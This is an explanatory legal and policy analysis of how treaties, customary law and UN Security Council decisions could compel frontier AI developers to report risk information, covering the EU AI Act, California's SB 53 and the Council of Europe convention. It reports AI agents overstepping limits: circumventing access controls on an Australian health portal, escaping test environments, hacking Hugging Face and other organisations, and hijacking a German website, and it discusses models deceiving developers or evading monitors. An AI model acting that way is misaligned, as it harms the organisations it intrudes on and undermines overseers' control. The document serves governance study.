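# Binding international instruments that could require AI developers to share risk information

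## How international law can reach a private AI developer

A binding international instrument, such as a treaty or a decision of the United Nations Security Council, creates legal obligations for states. An instrument on AI risk would require each state to make the AI companies on its territory report what they know about the dangers of their models, and to pass the important parts on to other governments. As of December 2026, no instrument imposes this duty worldwide, or even on all the states that host leading AI companies. Some jurisdictions require reports under their own law, and many companies have made voluntary promises. Governments have also started to discuss the problem. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that on 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks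 of increasingly capable AI.

There is a fair amount of evidence on whether states could create that duty and how they would have to design it for the reports to arrive, because governments have already tried something similar for weapons, terrorism, nuclear accidents and disease.

### What developers know, and who else needs it

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul define frontier AI as models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). This definition is relative, so the frontier moves whenever someone trains a more capable model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the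 frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computation.

Corporate labs design almost all of the most powerful AI models, train them on privately made chips and run them in commercial data centres (Baker, 2024, *International law and advanced AI*). States that exchange data about their missiles can get it from their own armed forces, but a government that wants to know what an AI model can do usually has to ask a company.

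Risk information is what the company knows about the dangers of its models. There are five kinds: results of dangerous-capability tests, incidents, near misses, security breaches, and safeguards together with the internal use of unreleased models. Different outsiders need each kind for different reasons.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The developer's home government needs the results to judge whether a release calls for precautions. Other governments need them too, because people on their territory will probably be able to use the model. Their hospitals and power companies may also have to fix security flaws in their software before attackers get the model. Baker suggests that states could require a warning for models that reach agreed capability thresholds.

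An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and the state where the harm occurred most urgently needs to know about it. In 2026, a foreign company knew about a break-in at an Australian agency for some weeks before the Australian government did. In June, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) was looking up Australian health spending when it met access controls on a government statistics portal and worked around them. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, it opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI says it became aware of this in August, during a review it began partly because some of its agents had escaped from a test environment in July. It told Australia on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)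 reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patient records, so the harm looks slight.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It does not call for an emergency response, but regulators and other developers need many such reports to see which problems recur. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports collecting them by pointing to other fields, where governments gather reports of near misses along with equipment failures and medical complications. Pooled reports narrow the gap between what industry and government know and help them coordinate fixes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident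 Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, because broad mandatory rules could bury the serious signals and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The concern about volume is reasonable, but a voluntary channel lets each company judge how close an event came to causing harm, and the Forum's members are the companies that a mandatory rule would bind.

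A security breach occurs when an outsider or a disloyal employee gains unauthorized access to a developer's systems. The worst loss would be a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's controls. The home state's security services need to know who was responsible. Other developers may be facing the same intruder, and other states may have to deal with whoever ends up with the stolen copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts security breaches as part of incident reporting. They are a separate category here because a report that describes an unfixed vulnerability is useful to the next attacker, so fewer people should see it.

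The last kind of risk information covers safeguards and the internal use of unreleased models. Outsiders can't test these models as they can products on sale, because only the developer's staff can use them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly use such models to automate their own AI research, with little outside oversight. A misaligned or compromised model in that position could tamper with safety research or poison the training data of its successors. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose details such as how long these models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Such disclosures are best suited to regulators and trusted outside examiners. One such examiner, David Rein of the evaluation group METR,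 spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only summaries, because full details could help competitors, attackers, or even a misaligned model trying to evade its safeguards.

### From a state's duty to a company's report

Treaties and Security Council decisions normally bind states. A company does not sign a treaty, and another government generally can't hold it to one. Baker sees two ways around this. States can promise to impose the rules through their domestic law, or the treaty can place duties directly on corporations, which is less common in international law. Even with direct duties, he thinks, enforcement would probably still fall mainly to states. In practice, then, the duty has to travel along a chain:

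international duty → national law → developer → national authority → other states or an international body

The national authority is the government office that collects reports from companies and passes them on internationally. The first two links already have an example. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that when the European Union ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies through its AI Act. So a company in the EU has to read the AI Act to find out what it must do.

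A hypothetical case shows how international law can fail to reach a private developer. Calder, a developer in a country called Norland, is testing a new model when it escapes the test environment and enters the control network of a power company in another country, Sudland. Calder's engineers shut the model down within the hour, and there is no power outage. Sudland still needs to know about the incident, because the software flaw that let the model in has not been fixed.

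Suppose first that Norland signed a treaty on reporting but never ratified it. Sudland then has no right to a report, and that is the end of the matter. Or suppose Norland did ratify, but its parliament never passed the law that would bind companies. Calder's lawyers advise, correctly, that the company owes nobody a report. Norland has broken its promise to Sudland and Calder has broken nothing. (In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law automatically, but a clause telling states to "ensure" reporting still gives a company no form, deadline or address.)

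Even if Norland has a good law, Sudland may not hear about the episode. The engineer who read the logs may file it as a failed test, so nobody at Calder who knows about the law hears of it. If Calder does report it, the report may go to a national authority with three staff, none of whom can tell whether it is serious. If they can tell, they may pass it to Norland's intelligence service, which would rather keep the software flaw for its own use. In that last case, Sudland hears nothing even though Calder complied and the law worked.

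Some of these breaks exist today, and the best documented is the missing national law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, in the sampled jurisdictions outside the EU, no provider currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. South Korea comes closest to an exception. It has binding obligations for providers of general-purpose models, but its AI statute creates no channel for reporting incidents. The sample covers only middle powers, so the finding doesn't extend to the United States or China, where the leading developers are.

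The World Internet Conference found that six of the 24 countries it looked at had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven had relatively stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The conference scored the countries itself, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and I would treat the counts as rough.

 

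The United States and China have meanwhile moved directly to sharing information between governments. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments can share only what they know, and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* had already listed the lack of private-sector involvement among the problems with such a channel.

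### Treaty, Security Council decision, custom and soft law

A binding international instrument can take several legal forms, which differ in who makes them, whom they bind and what happens after a breach.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that negotiate it | States that ratify or join it | The state must stop and make good the damage. Other parties may suspend their own duties if the breach is serious, or sue if both sides accept a court. |
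| Security Council decision | The Council's fifteen members, by nine votes and without a veto from any of the five permanent members | All UN member states | The Council can impose sanctions, if its members agree to. |
| Customary law | No single author: it grows from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it | All states, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming | The state must stop and make good the damage, though often no court has jurisdiction. |
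| Soft law | Governments, international bodies or companies | Nobody, legally | Criticism and loss of reputation. |

A treaty can have many signatories but too few ratifications to enter into force. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe convention, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from the organisation's member states, to enter into force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, explains that signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mostly as a signal.

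*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no treaty other than the convention among the international AI instruments it surveys, and describes the convention's obligations as principles for states to implement domestically. The one newer agreement, signed in July 2026, founds a World AI Cooperation Organization whose purposes include promoting safe AI, but only 29 countries signed it.

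A UN Security Council decision does not need ratification. It can bind every UN member on the day the Council adopts it, usually under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council order measures after finding a threat to the peace. The states concerned must still pass national laws that bind developers, so the remaining steps are the same as under a treaty.

Customary law already contains something close to a duty to warn. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known of the mines and had given no warning. A lawyer for Sudland would certainly cite the case. But Albania's liability rested on what Albania knew, and in the AI case Calder has the knowledge. It is much less clear that custom obliges a government to find out what a company knows.

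### What voluntary arrangements cannot compel

Most current activity is in soft law. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have since joined, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They promised to share, "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The promise does not mention other governments, such as Australia's. The G7 has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* publishes companies' accounts of how they follow it. The OECD does not check these accounts, and it tells companies to leave out confidential information, which removes much of what a foreign government would most want to read. By late November 2026, the list of reporting organisations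 included none from China and did not name Meta or xAI. Six large American developers have also agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern with one another, but the Forum is still exploring sharing with governments. Companies' own safety policies can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on information sharing because its policy relied on words like "may" and "aim to". A company can decline to join any of these arrangements, or join and leave out unfavourable information, and no government gains a legal right to the missing information.

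## What AI developers and states must already disclose

The laws that compel AI developers to report are national or state laws, plus one EU law, and each has them report to an authority of the government that made it. The table lists the main ones, along with the voluntary US federal arrangement for comparison.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What, and how fast | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
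| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Serious incidents: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
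| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | Critical safety incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents: 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Applies from January 2027 |
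| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators in China | Cyberspace authorities and, for critical infrastructure, the police | Larger network incidents: 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws, heavier for concealment | In force since November 2025 |
| US federal framework | Developers that agree to take part | The federal government | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | None in the order | Executive order of June 2026 |

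### What each law covers

The EU's duty covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The usual test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all passed by mid-2025 (Crouse, 2025, *New EU AI Act Compliance Guide Released*). Providers outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it if they put the model on the EU market (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*). Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act's only deadline for these reports is "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental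 rights.

The deadlines in days come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. They run from when a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model played a part in an incident. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, while the root cause can come in a later report. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Theft of a model's weights counts by itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day deadline.

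The reporting rules for near misses are much weaker. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines the term, but companies have to report near-miss data only when it seems connected to an incident that did occur. The AI Office does receive some information before any incident, because companies that sign the code give it their full safety framework within five business days of approving it and report on their risk assessment when they bring a model to market.

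The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. A company that does not sign must still report serious incidents, but it may propose its own way of complying, so the two-day and five-day limits do not automatically apply to it.

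A separate duty in Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

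California's SB 53 covers far fewer events. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers to report theft of model weights or loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results. One category of incident requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California does better on unreleased models. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, by default every three months.

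According to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, reported in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require developers to report near misses. Neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, or to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The two also use different categories of harm, so a report that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. Other jurisdictions require even less. Across the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping, which include the EU, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

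New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to follow California's text more closely. The rewritten act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly has longer to report it.

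Federal law could still displace both statutes. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but overriding a state statute would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Short of that, SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

The June 2026 executive order created no such federal rule. It called for a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to top models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework still works as a licensing system because the government has used export controls and informal requests to hold models back. Developers in that position have good reason to cooperate, but the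 framework concerns access before release, not incidents that happen afterward.

Britain's experience suggests that voluntary access can reveal a lot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models under agreements with the companies, ran one simulated hacking exercise 122 times. According to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, some of them against real people and organisations, and it published the results. The companies decided when the EU's cybersecurity agency could test their models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release but waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos.

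China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but they are part of general cybersecurity measures. These measures cover incidents that damage networks, information systems or data in China, whether the cause is an attack, a defect or human error. An AI company that suffers a serious intrusion must report it within hours. The measures provide for lighter treatment of operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. They do not require a laboratory to report that its model was found in testing to be able to help design a pathogen, because no network incident has occurred.

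### Enforcement in Europe and the testing exemption

The AI Office already had a difficult case when its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

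In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. On 7 September, after the press had reported the episode, the European Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is a fair description of most of the world. But OpenAI had signed a code with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so in Europe the argument has to be about whether this breach was serious or when OpenAI learned of it.

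By November the Commission was openly dissatisfied. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission still lacked complete information. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* lists the questions she sent OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November: how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. A regulator with a working reporting system should not have to ask for most of these basic facts.

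Her remark about companies' own ignorance matters for any reporting law, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does nothing about incidents nobody there has noticed. OpenAI learned in August of the June intrusion in Australia, so no such rule would have produced a report in July. Under the code, signatories must also monitor for incidents, but that obligation is much harder to check than the date on a report.

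The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, or go on to evaluate the model itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

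Formal investigations may come next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, relying on unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) did not confirm this, and reported the Commission's statement that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. (Bloomberg's sources say the questions about the break-ins were sent in October and Virkkunen says November, so there may have been two rounds.) So four months into enforcement, nobody has paid a fine for failing to report an AI incident, and the Commission has not yet formally accused anyone.

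If it does, the companies will probably argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, and the models that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out, and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

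Officials have offered at least three ways around the problem. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This would bring unreleased models under the Act, though the Act's preamble excludes models used only in internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A Commission official gave a narrower interpretation in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once the model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company has nothing to report if someone stops its model partway out of the test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the failure might lie in the companies' risk assessment during internal research.

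Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, was less sure. He thinks the Commission's promise to decide case by case leaves too little legal certainty, and that the Act needs updating if the broad reading of the exemption is right. Uuk's reading is more sensible as policy, but Lagodinsky's concern better reflects how a court might rule, because the exemption protects an activity, which in this case was a test.

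### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI contains the closest thing to a treaty duty to share risk information, but it still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. It would take effect about three months after receiving them.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join it must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to these, and to document the results. They must also make sure that people can get enough information about a system to contest a decision that seriously affects them. The convention does not set a deadline for developers to disclose risk information or specify who should receive it.

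The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or "take other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and can change the declaration later. The negotiators needed this flexibility to keep states with very different regulatory traditions, including the United States, at the talks. As a result, two parties can both comply while one regulates frontier developers by statute and the other relies on much looser measures.

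A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect human rights law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. A government that treats a model's hacking abilities as a security matter could withhold the test results on this ground. The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This wording handles an escaped agent better than the AI Act does, because it depends on what the test might do to others rather than on whether the product has reached the market.

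Article 25 is the provision closest to the subject. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article expressly includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector, so the drafters did consider governments telling each other what companies had found. But "as appropriate" lets the government that has the information decide when to share it, and the article sets no trigger, deadline or format. A warning about a flaw in a power grid's software would also have to concern human rights or democracy. It could if lives depended on the power, but a reluctant government could argue otherwise.

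Follow-up relies on reports that each state submits to a conference of the parties within two years of joining the convention and periodically after that. These reports describe the laws and policies each state has used to implement the convention, and are unlikely to cover recent incidents. Parties in a dispute must negotiate or use other peaceful means, and the convention creates no court or compulsory arbitration.

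The convention's geographic reach is also limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that eleven states outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations. Five were Latin American and the others wealthy OECD members. No state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part, so China did not help write the text.

### Whether custom already requires a warning

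Customary international law binds the United States and China even if they sign no treaty. If it already obliged states to warn each other about dangerous models, a new instrument would only need to add procedure. The best authority for such a duty is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters that killed more than forty sailors. The court held that Albania should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching British warships, and it had almost two hours to do so. The court relied on "elementary considerations of humanity", freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory against the rights of other states.

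Suppose Calder tells Norland, its home state in the earlier example, that a Calder model is inside the network of Sudland's power company. Norland would then be in much the same position as Albania in 1949, because it would know of a specific danger, know who was threatened and have time to warn them. Norland's lawyers would struggle to explain why a government's duty to warn about mines does not extend to this danger.

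The parallel is weaker if Norland has only a test result showing that an unreleased model could break into most power grids. The model is still on Calder's servers, so there is no immediate danger like that of a ship approaching a minefield. If Norland never asked Calder anything, the judgment helps Sudland little, since the court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because it controlled the waters. The court did let Britain prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence. It also said that a state can't answer a request for an explanation simply by pleading ignorance, so Norland would at least owe Sudland a proper reply.

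In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country, including a low probability of disaster. The home state should require that such activities be authorised and their risks assessed. If an assessment shows a risk, the state should notify the countries likely to be affected and share the technical information behind the assessment. In an emergency it should notify them without delay and by the fastest means it has. These rules would suit the test result well, and Norland could not use the excuse that it never asked.

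The articles have three limitations. They are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law, and some of the detailed procedure does not. They also let a state withhold data vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and Norland and Calder would each describe most of what Sudland wants to know in those terms. Finally, they apply only to harm through "physical consequences", because the commission wanted to exclude the cross-border effects of things like monetary policy. A blackout that stops a hospital's ventilators meets this requirement, but the theft of a million patient records might not.

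*Pulp Mills*, a 2010 judgment of the same court, shows how customary international law affects private companies. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river that forms their border. The court held that a state must pass suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. It added that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity risks significant cross-border damage. In 2015, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court added the duty most relevant here, that a state must notify and consult its neighbour if the assessment confirms the risk.

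A government that lets its AI companies work unobserved falls short of that standard, if the standard applies to AI. But the court was talking about the environment, and rivers in particular. The remedy for failing to notify was also weak. The court found that Uruguay had breached a bilateral treaty by not informing the joint river commission in time. But it found no unlawful pollution and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, so the one mill the company had built kept running.

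The International Court of Justice took the idea of prevention furthest in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It found that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. It included notification and consultation among the elements of due diligence. Emissions from one country mix with those from others and harm countries that the emitter could not identify in advance. The opinion is therefore helpful for AI risk, where the state "likely to be affected" by a widely available model may be any state. But an advisory opinion is not directly binding, and this one rests on decades of environmental treaties and practice, while AI has no comparable body of practice.

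Some governments reject the analogy with *Corfu Channel* even for cyberspace, before the question of AI arises. Britain won that case, but in 2021 it told the UN that state practice did not yet support a specific customary duty of due diligence in cyberspace, noting that states had agreed to call the equivalent cyber norm voluntary. Other governments accept the duty. This disagreement is a serious problem for Sudland because most of the harm it fears would arrive through a computer network.

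Customary international law probably requires a government to warn an identifiable country when it actually knows that a model on its territory is about to cause serious physical harm there. A duty to share worrying test results is arguable at best, and a duty to collect them from companies depends on extending environmental law to software. The threatened country would also have trouble finding a court to hear its claim. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so either could usually refuse to be sued there.

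### From one government to another

Under the EU's AI Act, a report to a national authority is confidential. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators only if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the Act does not require them to share it.

Under SB 53, California may forward an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The statute does not include foreign governments, so a warning to Japan or Australia would have to go through the federal government, and there is no provision for what the federal government should do with it.

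China's 2021 regulations on software vulnerabilities require a company that finds a flaw in its own product to tell the industry ministry within two days. But they also forbid anyone to give undisclosed vulnerability information to organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's provider. If a Chinese laboratory's model discovered a flaw in software that Sudland's power company had written for itself, the laboratory could tell the power company. If a firm in a third country had written the software, the laboratory could tell that firm but not the power company, even though the power company would be the one at risk.

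Very little of this would have helped Australia in the summer of 2026. The intrusion into its health statistics portal injured nobody, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent's behaviour met the deception test. New York's law did not yet apply. Under the EU code, OpenAI might have had to report to the EU within five days if the breach was serious and the testing exemption did not apply. The EU would then have needed a confidentiality agreement with Australia before passing on the details. A claim under customary international law would first have had to prove that the American government knew. Australia found out because OpenAI told it, which international law did not require OpenAI to do.

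## Ordering disclosure through the UN Security Council: powers and limits

A Security Council decision could require the United States to collect reports from its AI companies, like the one on the Australian intrusion, and to warn the affected country. It would also bind China, and neither country would have to ratify it. Lawyers have argued about such orders since 2001, when the Council first told all states to change their domestic laws. The Council can probably order states to impose reporting duties on AI developers if it first finds a threat to the peace and keeps the duties closely tied to that threat.

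### From a finding to a binding order

The United Nations Charter sets out the steps. Under Article 39, the Council must first find that there is a threat to the peace, or that a state has already broken the peace or committed aggression. Once it has done so, it can order measures under Chapter VII. (The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Council can also make binding decisions outside Chapter VII, but some governments dispute this and it would be unwise to build a new regime on it.)

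Article 41 of the UN Charter covers any measure the Security Council may order short of armed force. Its examples are familiar sanctions, such as cutting trade, transport and communications. They don't include making a government pass a reporting law, but the list is open because the article introduces it with the words "may include".

Article 25 makes the order binding, because every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council require action from all members or only some, so it could address the order only to the few states that host frontier developers. Ordering every state to comply would be safer, because a company could otherwise move its training runs to a country the order didn't cover. States without frontier developers would have little to do under such an order.

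If Norland's duty under the resolution conflicts with another treaty, the duty prevails under Article 103 of the UN Charter. In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist the Council's demand that it hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. The International Court of Justice declined to order interim protection for Libya because the Council's decision appeared to prevail over the treaty. Likewise, Norland could not withhold a warning from Sudland on the ground that a trade agreement obliges it to protect Calder's business secrets.

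Article 103 only settles conflicts between international agreements, so it would leave domestic law unchanged. Chinese companies would still have to obey China's ban on sending undisclosed software vulnerabilities abroad until China changed it, and China would be in breach of the resolution in the meantime. European law could cause a different problem, because the EU is not a UN member and its courts review the laws that carry out Council decisions. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a regulation that had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, because he had no fair chance to contest the case against him. An AI developer in Europe could bring a similar challenge if the reporting law gave it no way to protect its legitimate secrets.

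Some governments would also say that the UN has no authority over how they regulate their own companies. Article 2(7) protects matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. An opponent could answer that a general reporting rule is not an enforcement measure. That argument would be hard to win because past orders on terrorism and weapons placed extensive requirements on states' banking and criminal law.

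### Nine votes and no veto

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution on a matter of substance needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. The Council has long let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971, even though the Charter's phrase "concurring votes", read literally, seems to require all five permanent members to vote yes.

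Suppose eight elected members and one permanent member vote for a resolution on AI reporting, and the other six members abstain. The resolution passes with nine votes and binds the six as well. If one of the nine abstains instead, the resolution fails with eight votes, even though no member voted against it. It also fails if fourteen members vote yes and one permanent member votes no.

Two rival drafts on weapons in outer space failed in the Security Council within a month in 2024, one because of a veto and the other because it had too few votes. In April, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that had won thirteen votes. In May, a Russian draft got seven votes for and seven against, with one abstention, which left it short of the nine it needed.

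A party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on it under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not under Chapter VII. A permanent member that hosts a frontier developer could therefore veto a Chapter VII order to hand over that developer's records, even if the developer's model had just shut down another country's hospitals. It could not undo a general reporting duty it had already voted for, which is a good reason to create the duty before an incident gives that member a reason to veto it.

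### Whether AI is a threat to the peace

The Council has a lot of freedom in making findings under Article 39. According to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent organisation Security Council Report, these findings are more political than legal, and the Charter's main security provisions do not depend on the technology involved. The Council has never made such a finding about AI in general, and NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) describes the meaning of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". The best guide to how the Council might approach AI is how it has treated other cross-border dangers.

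| Resolution | What the Council found | What it did about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001), terrorism | Any act of international terrorism is a threat to international peace and security | Ordered all states to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' funds and take steps to prevent attacks, including early warning to other states |
| 1540 (2004), weapons proliferation | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security | Ordered all states to pass laws keeping these weapons from non-state groups |
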